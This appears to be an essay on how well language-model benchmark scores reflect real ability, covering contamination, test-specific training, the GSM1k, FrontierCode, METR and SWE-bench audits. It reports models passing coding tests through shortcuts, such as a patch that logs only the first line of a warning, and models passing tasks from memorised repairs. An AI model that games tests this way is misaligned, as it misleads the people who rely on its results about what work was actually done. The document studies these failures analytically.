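### A fresh copy of a school arithmetic test

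*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) ran a version of the ImageNet experiment on language models. The school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, and their answers, have been public since 2021. For the paper, human writers composed about 1,200 new problems without help from language models, and the researchers matched them to the old ones in difficulty and number of steps. They kept the new test, GSM1k, private.

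Scores fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems (the first version of the paper gave 13). Models of almost every size from Microsoft's Phi series and the French company Mistral did worse, while the leading models of the time, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Models that were especially good at predicting the wording of GSM8K's problems tended to lose more, which suggests that they had memorised some of them. The link was only moderate, so memorisation probably does not explain the whole loss.

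This result supports the defenders less firmly than the ImageNet result does. The ImageNet models' scores all fell together, whereas here some models lost 8 points and others none, which is enough to reverse the order of two models that are 5 points apart. But the drops were small compared with the progress on the test. Even the overfitted models could solve many problems they had certainly never seen, and the best models' scores were close to accurate, perhaps partly because a model that can already solve nearly all the problems has little to gain from remembering the answers.

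### Unequal preparation for the same kind of test

A model can also be well prepared for a benchmark without having seen any of the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of the coming test while training the model. For instance, a developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the training data, or try several data mixtures and keep the one that does best on benchmarks. The three researchers do not regard this as cheating.

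They tested 56 models with downloadable parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. They chose November 2023 as a dividing line, because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices at about that time. Newer models might also be better simply because more computing went into them, so the researchers fitted this equation:

$$A=\alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

A is accuracy and C is the amount of computing used in pretraining, the main phase of training. The constant r is the score from guessing, cₑ is the point where models start to do better than guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage for the same amount of computing. That advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

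The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before the test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics exercises for GSM8K. Older models improved greatly and newer ones only a little. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero.

Two further experiments make it hard to explain this any other way. In one, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the extra training to a copy of each of the larger old models. The trained copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, leads similar to those of the newer models. In the other, they changed only the format. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, do not normally show the model a list of options. Instead, the grader checks which answer the model assigns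 the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In that format, newer models had no significant lead on either test. When the researchers listed the options as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. Removing the options from MMLU cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8.

The newer models had therefore mostly become better at multiple-choice tests, without knowing much more law or chemistry. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Unequal preparation for the tests also distorted rankings. Qwen 1.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, looked better than Meta's Llama 2, and Pythia, a family built for research, did no better than guessing. After equal preparation, all three families performed about the same for the amount of computing used to train them.

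Unequal preparation for the tests also distorted the apparent rate of progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a curve of the best accuracy available for each amount of computing and measured how far newer models had raised it. Giving the models equal preparation cut that improvement to about a sixth, which suggests that rising scores can overstate how fast the field is moving. But the comparison holds computing constant, and companies were also using much more of it, which raised accuracy before and after the adjustment, so the result does not mean that five sixths of all progress was false. The curve also leaves out the gain from making models smaller. Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B after similar amounts of pretraining, although it has about a ninth of the parameters and is much cheaper to run.

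### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can forbid this kind of training, or even detect it reliably. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers responded by letting everyone train that way.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the remedy on a larger scale. They took 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and trained each model separately on practice material for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 prepared models. To see whether two benchmarks agreed about which models were better, they used Kendall's τ:

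$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs of models in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For the models as released, the average τ was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Even tests of the same subject often disagreed. After equal preparation, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average τ for NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions that had looked like an outlier, rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

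Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in scores a single number per model could explain. It explained 70% for the models as released and 86% after preparation. When one model seems better at medicine and another at mathematics, much of the difference may therefore come from what they were trained on.

The 61 models ranged from one with 70 million parameters to several with 14 billion. Almost any test can distinguish models that different, so high agreement is easier to reach than it would be among five leading models. The method also needs access that outsiders often lack, because some companies do not readily let customers train their commercial models further, and many benchmarks no longer come with practice material. Scores after equal preparation show how good a model could become at a task, which matters to a firm that plans to adapt one, but most customers will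 use a chatbot as it comes and need the ordinary score.

### Indices that combine many tests

Where nobody can prepare the models equally, evaluators can at least combine many tests, so that no single one decides the result. A plain average works badly for this, because few models have taken all the same tests and a point on an easy test is not worth a point on a hard one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, deals with both problems by using a method from school examinations. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that the score will be about

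$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Suppose a is 0.1 for two benchmarks, with difficulties of 100 and 140. A model with a capability of 130 should get 95% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. If its successor has a capability of 140, it should get 98% and 50%. The same improvement adds 3 points to one score and 23 to the other, while the index rises by 10 points. The index also makes it possible to compare an old model with a new one that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests and so connect the scales.

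Averaging scores across tests removes test-specific gains only if those gains differ from test to test. In the worst case calculated earlier, where abilities had a standard deviation of 3 points and gains one of 6, a single score had a correlation of 0.45 with ability. Averaging nine tests with unrelated gains cuts the standard deviation of the gains from 6 to 2 and raises the correlation to 0.83. But if half the variance in the gains is common to all nine tests, because some companies train their models for tests in general, the correlation rises only to 0.56, and adding more tests of that sort could not raise it above 0.58.

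### Do scores agree because everyone trains for the same tests?

Sceptics can use that calculation to make a good reply to the evidence on agreement. If a company trains a model for all the popular tests at once, the model will do well on all of them, and the results will agree whether or not the tests measure anything else. An index would then accurately measure the effort spent on benchmarks.

Company publications only partly show which benchmarks developers train for. Baack and colleagues found that few benchmarks were widely used in the 2025 announcements, which suggests that developers were not all training for the same set. But 10 of the 15 most popular included mathematics, so training for one could easily help with another. A company may also train for tests that it never mentions.

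Zhang and colleagues have better evidence, because they compared the benchmark rankings with a measure that was not a benchmark. They collected Wikipedia articles, question-and-answer posts and scientific preprints from 2025, all newer than any of the models, so no company could have trained a model to memorise them. They then measured how well each model predicted this text, which is the task that pretraining teaches and has no exam format to practise. For the models as released, the ranking by text prediction agreed only modestly with the benchmark rankings, with an average τ of 0.48. After equal preparation, the average rose to 0.74.

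Models' ability to predict new text before any preparation also forecast their benchmark ranking afterwards. For base models, which have only been pretrained, the average τ was 0.78. If benchmarks agreed only because models had practised for them, performance on text that nobody wrote as a test should not predict the ranking. The result was much weaker, at 0.51, for models trained further to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues expected this because such training makes models better at answering questions and worse at predicting ordinary text, but the check therefore works less well for the kind of model most people use.

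### Forecasts and open problems in mathematics

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most groups had expected too little of AI. If benchmark gains came mostly from training for tests, people who relied on them should have expected too much. The general public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

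FrontierMath is itself a benchmark, and OpenAI commissioned and largely owns its problems, so a score that beats the forecasts might show only that companies optimised for it harder than anyone had foreseen. Todd's review also covers revenue, which is not a test score. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Customers pay for many reasons besides ability, but they are unlikely to have spent that much on models that were only good at benchmarks.

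Famous open problems are better evidence about mathematical ability because models had no answer to memorise. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November mathematicians working with AI removed the need for the outside force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI in the same month.

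It is disputed how much of the Navier–Stokes work was the models' own. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if the method was borrowed, finishing the proof was far beyond the models of 2023, so the rise in mathematics scores since then does reflect a rise in mathematical ability. We cannot tell from the proofs whether a particular 5-point gain on a benchmark was real, or which of two leading models is better. OpenAI's solution also took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, which is much more computation than a customer gets when asking a chatbot a maths question.

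## The view that scores never measured what their names suggest

Some critics doubt that even a new benchmark fairly measures the ability it is named after. Critics who quote Strathern and people who defend benchmarks both tend to assume that it does. If the doubters are right, a model's first score on a benchmark could mean something different from what the name suggests, even with no leaked answers or special training.

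### The museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares benchmarks that researchers present as measures of general ability to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street picture book. The museum supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world, but when the monster Grover opens the last door, labelled "Everything Else", he finds himself outdoors. The paper's main examples of such benchmarks are ImageNet for vision and GLUE for language understanding.

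"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues that tasks meant to represent a general ability should come from a theory of what that ability consists of, but that researchers used whatever was available. GLUE's makers collected 30 proposals from colleagues. They dropped some because of licensing problems or awkward data formats, or because models already did them too well, and ended up with nine, none of which tested understanding of what speakers imply without saying it. ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for a different purpose, so the list includes both individual dog breeds and "New Zealand beach".

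These choices favour some people over others. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Raji and colleagues cite a finding that Hindi search terms would have produced very different pictures of weddings and spice.

Suppose network A recognises 90% of the objects in American photographs and 50% of those in Indian ones, while network B recognises 75% of both. On a test with nine American photographs for every Indian one, A scores 86% and B scores 75%. With equal numbers of each, A's score falls to 70% and B's stays the same. The test's designers could defensibly base the mix on the world's population, the contents of the web or the location of a company's customers. They have to decide whose photographs matter more, which is why Raji and colleagues regard every dataset as value-laden.

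A finite sample can represent something much larger, as when pollsters estimate the views of millions of voters from a thousand interviews. This works because pollsters know who belongs to the electorate and can draw from it at random, but nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for well-defined jobs such as transcribing speech, where people can compare the test with the job itself. They therefore object mainly to claims so broad that nobody can say what the tasks are a sample of, and less to the number of tasks.

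Zhang and colleagues found that benchmarks agreed after models were given equal preparation, which is a harder problem for this view. If the choice of tasks were wholly arbitrary, different choices should have produced more disagreement. But those benchmarks all used tasks that were practical to test, so their agreement is weak evidence about work that no benchmark covers.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

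In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark makers deal with construct validity. They searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model cut these to 522, and 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

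A reviewer answered 21 questions about each paper, covering the ability being tested, the task, the scoring and the paper's claims. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school word problems, and the scoring checks whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one.

Nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere. About 22% did not define the ability they were testing. Of the definitions that the others gave, 47.8% concerned something with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases the makers took all their questions from whatever data was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so for part of the test. Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations:

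| Recommendation | Reason or finding |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Even a negative definition helps, such as that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | 21.1% of benchmarks used structured answer formats, which a model may get wrong although it knows the answer |
| Choose representative questions | AIME, a mathematics exam without calculators, uses convenient numbers, so it does not predict how models handle awkward ones |
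| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% took at least some questions from existing benchmarks |
| Prepare for contamination | Makers can keep some questions secret and check whether models have already seen the rest |
| Compare models statistically | Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimated the uncertainty |
| Analyse the errors | If models fail for reasons unrelated to the ability, the test needs changing |
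| Justify the benchmark's validity | Only 53.4% offered evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to |

The percentages describe what papers reported, and a benchmark can work well even if its makers never defended it. The reviewers also had to use judgement. On 46 papers that two people coded independently, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Bean and colleagues covered only conference papers, so they missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

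They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics. They object mainly when people stretch the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning", for which the same score is poor evidence.

### Why weak tests survive

Researchers have known about these faults for years. Eriksson and colleagues, who reviewed about 100 studies critical of benchmarks, say the faults persist partly because of incentives. Researchers gain more from publishing a new model than from evaluating one carefully. Much of the field's testing also comes from industry, which prefers tasks that could be very profitable. Large companies have the computers and data to do well on tests that require a lot of data, and their share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Academics who accept those tests as the standard may come to depend on the companies' equipment.

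The review also covers what happens when benchmark makers lose sight of the people who will use a system. One team compared what doctors said they wanted from AI with existing medical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks did not meet the doctors' needs, and none covered the tasks they wanted most urgently. Similarly, models that waste a lot of energy can reach the top of a leaderboard that ranks only by accuracy.

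Eriksson and colleagues describe an image classifier that seemed very good at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the classifier had learned to look for the tube. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%. The original score was therefore misleading for untreated patients, the ones a hospital would want the tool for. A score can mislead in this way without anyone cheating or tuning the model for the test.

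### From passing tests to useful software

Coding is a good subject for checking how well scores match what people want, because programmers regularly decide whether to accept each other's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from jsonschema, an open-source C++ project, in which the model has to write a single function, LOG_WARNING, and use it to print all the program's warnings. When a warning ran to several lines, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place.

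The user sees the right text, so a test of the program's output passes. But if another programmer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the file will receive only the first line of each long warning, and the rest will still go to the screen. Under the criteria for this task, the shortcut is a reason to reject the original change.

If we call this patch good code because it passes the tests, we assume that the tests cover everything that matters to the project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes it accepts. We also assume that the tests are right, though OpenAI points out that they can be too strict because their writers had one particular fix in mind. Even a perfect LOG_WARNING function is of little use to people who never read warnings, so to call the patch useful software, we must also assume that it reaches users and does something they want.

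METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the assumption about maintainers. It asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, without telling them which were which. The AI patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so that a model that matched the human merge rate would get 100%.

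The merge rate averaged 24 points below the benchmark score after this correction and 35 points below without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged their work on about 23%, or 33% after the correction. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy, but others broke other code or did not fix the problem. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. If the true figure were 55%, the gap would still be about 16 points.

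METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. A human programmer can usually revise a patch after the maintainer's comments, whereas the models had one attempt. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The study shows that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified did not mean a model could resolve 60% of such problems to the maintainers' satisfaction.

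### FrontierCode and the maintainers' standard

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's work. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. They wrote the grading criteria and marked some of them as "blockers", which a patch must satisfy to get any credit. A computer runs tests and checks that the model has not changed unrelated files. Any tests the model writes must fail on the old, broken code, because otherwise they would not detect the problem. A language model judges qualities such as readability.

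Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on the new one. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the best score in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Each patch that clears the blockers earns a weighted share of the remaining credit, so a model that cleared them on 60% of the tasks and earned 82% of the credit there would score about 49%. A score of 49.1% therefore does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's patches.

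FrontierCode comes closer to a maintainer's decision than unit tests do, but it is still a proxy, because maintainers write the criteria in advance and software applies them. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution also differs from the change the project merged. Cognition made these corrections partly because its reviewers kept finding subtle flaws in the originals. The benchmark may therefore hold models to a higher standard than the projects apply to people.

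Changing the standard can also change how models rank. Cognition's own coding model, SWE-2, came third of eight on FrontierCode 1.1 with 50.0%, but sixth on version 2.0 with 23.9%. Results can differ even more between coding benchmarks. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives SWE-2 and Claude Fable 5.1 almost the same score on FrontierCode 1.1, 50.0% and 50.9%. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests agents on command-line tasks, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 55.8%.

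This may be partly because the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. One Terminal-Bench task specifies in detail which functions to write, which to leave out and how the grader will measure speed. FrontierCode gives shorter instructions, and the model has to work out the rest from the project. The best model "for coding" may therefore depend on which kind of work a customer needs done.

### From good code to useful software

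As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match the extra coding. If activity rises by the full 180% and releases by 30%, each unit of activity produces less than half as many releases as before.

Poor code is only one possible explanation. MIT Sloan attributes the difference to human bottlenecks, since AI mostly helps at the start of a project and people still do much of the later work. A feature written in an afternoon can wait weeks for approval. Releases might also have become larger, and demand limits downloads however good the software is. The result shows that a large increase in coding can produce a much smaller increase in finished software, which a benchmark of separate coding tasks cannot detect. Given these other explanations, it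 does not show that coding benchmarks overstate the quality of AI's code.

METR had an earlier warning of this in early 2025, when it found that AI tools slowed open-source developers down, even though the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. The slowdown surprised METR and other experts, but METR now thinks the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions makes it slightly less surprising. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the finding may be out of date.

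### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

People who rely on benchmarks can reply that every measure is imperfect, and that a proxy is useful as long as its relationship to the outcome stays stable and somebody keeps checking it. METR itself says that benchmarks carry some signal and that people can use them to compare models. If maintainers accepted 40% of every model's passing patches, a customer could multiply each score by 0.4, and the ranking would be correct.

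This works only if the acceptance rate is similar for every model. Suppose model X passes the tests on 70% of the tasks and model Y on 60%, but maintainers accept 40% of X's passing patches and 50% of Y's. X then produces acceptable work on 28% of the tasks and Y on 30%, so the benchmark ranks them in the wrong order. METR found differences of this kind, with GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models in the study.

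The relationship between benchmark scores and merge rates can also change over time. METR's data give weak evidence of a worrying trend, in which the corrected merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so nobody can safely apply METR's acceptance rates to the models of late 2026. Having checked a benchmark once is of little help if companies have spent the following year training for it.

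Evaluators can at least check coding scores against a maintainer's decision. "Reasoning" and "harmlessness" have no equivalent check that everyone accepts, and some mathematicians doubt that solving problems adequately measures even mathematics. Psychologists developed construct validity because they faced a similar problem and could not observe traits such as personality directly. They check whether a test agrees with other tests of the same trait and differs from tests of other traits.

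Some AI safety benchmarks do badly on the second check. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding by Ren and colleagues that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability. A company could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher safety score as an advance in safety. Evaluators cannot determine from that score alone whether the benchmark adds anything to what they already know from capability tests.

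### Why a harder test does not repair the fault

If this view is right, replacing an exhausted benchmark with a harder one of the same kind achieves little. Raji and colleagues write that the solution to the museum's problem "is not to add more rooms". A version of SWE-bench with longer, harder tasks would lower scores and separate the leading models again. But if it still graded patches only by running the project's tests, it would give full credit for a warning function like Opus 4.8's.

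Sometimes the simplest fix is to make a smaller claim. A result on SWE-bench Verified is good evidence that a model can make the tests pass for reported problems in 12 Python projects. Calling it a measure of software engineering adds assumptions that someone has to check. Companies have little reason to advertise the narrower description, but a buyer can insist on it.

Raji and colleagues also recommend other ways to study broad abilities. Evaluators can examine the kinds of mistakes a system makes, compare its results for different groups of people, or remove parts of the system to see what each contributes. These methods do not usually produce a single number for a leaderboard, but they can help with decisions for which a single number is a poor guide. In an example that Raji and colleagues take from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, but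 someone who wants to eat a wild mushroom may need a classifier that is right at least 99% of the time.

When the claim has to stay broad, people must still choose what to count. FrontierCode's maintainers decided it was unacceptable to print part of a warning with one method and the rest with another. A user of the same program might care only that the warning appears, and the owner of a small company might accept untidy code for a lower price. With more accurate measurement, each of them could see how well a model meets their own standard, but someone would still have to decide whose standard a benchmark called "coding" should use.

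## Did rising scores on coding tests show rising ability?

In October 2023 the best model solved 2% of the problems in SWE-bench. By July 2026 models had passed 80% on both of its replacements, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. If benchmarks still track progress once models are optimised for them, most of that rise should reflect better programming rather than leaked answers and gaps in the grading. OpenAI has audited both replacements, and its figures are detailed enough to put limits on how much each of these contributed.

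### How a software repair becomes a test question

A pull request is a proposed set of edits to a project's code, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. *SWE-bench* collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. It kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported problem and also changed the project's tests. It then ran those tests on the code before and after the repair, and kept only the pull requests for which at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

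The model gets the code as it stood before the human repair, 438,000 lines on average, but does not see the tests. Its patch has to pass the tests that failed until the human repair, and a second group, typically about 50, that passed both before and after it. The second group checks whether the patch has broken anything else. The human repairs changed an average of 33 lines.

This is an easy way to get realistic tasks, but it has two weaknesses. The tests usually come from the same pull request as the repair, so they may check for details of the repair that aren't in the problem report. The repair is also public, so it may be in a model's training data.

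To check for memorisation, the researchers compared how well models did on tasks from before and after the start of 2023. When told which files to edit, Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. The researchers found this reassuring, but a difference would be hard to detect in a model that fails 95% of the time. They ran GPT-4 on only a quarter of the tasks to save money, and it solved 1.96% of the older ones and none of the newer ones.

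### From 1,699 problems to 500

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove the unfair tasks. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores one of its settings. To pass, a model must make the function issue a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers agreed on in a later discussion, which the model cannot see.

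OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague its description was, and again for how likely its tests were to reject a correct solution. OpenAI excluded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale, or if it had another major fault. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI excluded 68.3% in total. From the roughly 540 remaining, it selected 500, including as many as it could of those that would take an engineer over an hour and choosing the rest at random.

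GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 16% on SWE-bench and 33.2% on the new version. The model was the same, so none of the 17-point rise was progress. Some of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if impossible tasks had been lowering scores. Changing the harness could raise scores even more. On a 300-task selection from SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one.

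OpenAI also warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, but it had risen only six points in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test, OpenAI picked out the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

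In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. One task concerns Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wants its diagrams to show the type of value each variable holds. The tests begin by importing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the user's report. A correct solution that uses a different function name fails before the first test runs.

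In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not requested. In one task, a user reports that a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, misses the root zero when finding roots in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). The human repair fixed this and two other reported problems, and the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

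The 59.4% figure is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 that were hard for o3. That makes about 82 faulty tasks out of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. A model that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score about 84%, and the record of 80.9% was only about three points below that. Scores could have stopped rising for this reason alone, even if the models were still improving quickly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are bad.

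OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 did not reliably pass, so the audit was good at finding tests that were too strict but bad at finding tests that were too lenient. Lenient tests can let incorrect solutions pass, which made those tasks less likely to be audited.

### Remembered repairs

The 84% ceiling assumes that models fail the faulty tasks, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them comes from Django, a set of tools for building websites. The task's tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django may have added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and the model included it in its solution.

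A programmer who had read Django's release notes would also know this, and in ordinary work that would help. But the code in this task dates from before the parameter existed. The model passed because it had information about what Django's programmers did next, which nobody could work out from the problem report.

Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record had risen in the previous six months. Memory could therefore account for that whole rise, but this is not proof that it did, because earlier models may have passed some of the same tasks.

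OpenAI then tested three models for memorised repairs: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 the description, the human repair and the tests for each task, and 15 turns to draw details of the task out of each model. One judge model rated how much task-specific information the model produced. Where the signs of memorisation were strong, another judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

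Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of a Django task about usernames and reproduced the repair down to the line numbers. GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence about what should happen when a username is missing. It produced the exact condition the repair added, including a check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the code below it word for word. This example is weaker than the other two because the repair deleted those lines, so the model could have learned them from an earlier copy of the public project without seeing the repair.

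OpenAI says all three models could reproduce the repair or the exact wording of the description for certain tasks, but it published examples without rates, so the number of remembered repairs could be ten or several hundred. It concluded that improvements on Verified "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real-world software development. Its evidence supports this conclusion for scores close to the ceiling, but much less for the rise from 33.2% to the mid-70s, when many sound tasks were still unsolved.

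### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to avoid the known faults. Its tasks are larger, with human solutions averaging 107 lines across four files, and cover four programming languages.

Scale AI also tried to keep the tasks out of training data, and divided them into three sets:

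| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI keeps the tasks to check for overfitting later |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private projects bought from start-ups | Scale AI publishes only the results |

The open-source projects all have "copyleft" licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected these licences to discourage AI companies from training on the projects' code.

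To stop the tests from rejecting good solutions, people added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions the tests would call. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with this extra information and 8.4% without it. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the tests rejecting correct solutions, though more detailed instructions also make a task easier.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a LessWrong forum post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Its main criticism was that the tests were too lenient. In one task, people should be able to join an online forum with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so neither checks that case. Another task has a different problem. Its tests preserve a mistake that the project later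 corrected, in which an operator meaning "is not one of" behaved like "is one of", so a program that gets it right fails.

### The audit of July 2026

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion five months later. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reports that scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI published the audit on 8 July 2026, the same week it released its new model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

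An automatic filter examined all 731 tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks checked in two ways. In one, AI agents ran the tests and explored each project's code several times, and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of all 731). In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

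The auditors found four main faults. Some tests were too strict, and others checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. Some descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced, and others were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of the last fault from Open Library, a catalogue of books, in which the description specifies one space and the hidden test requires two. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation without naming a replacement.

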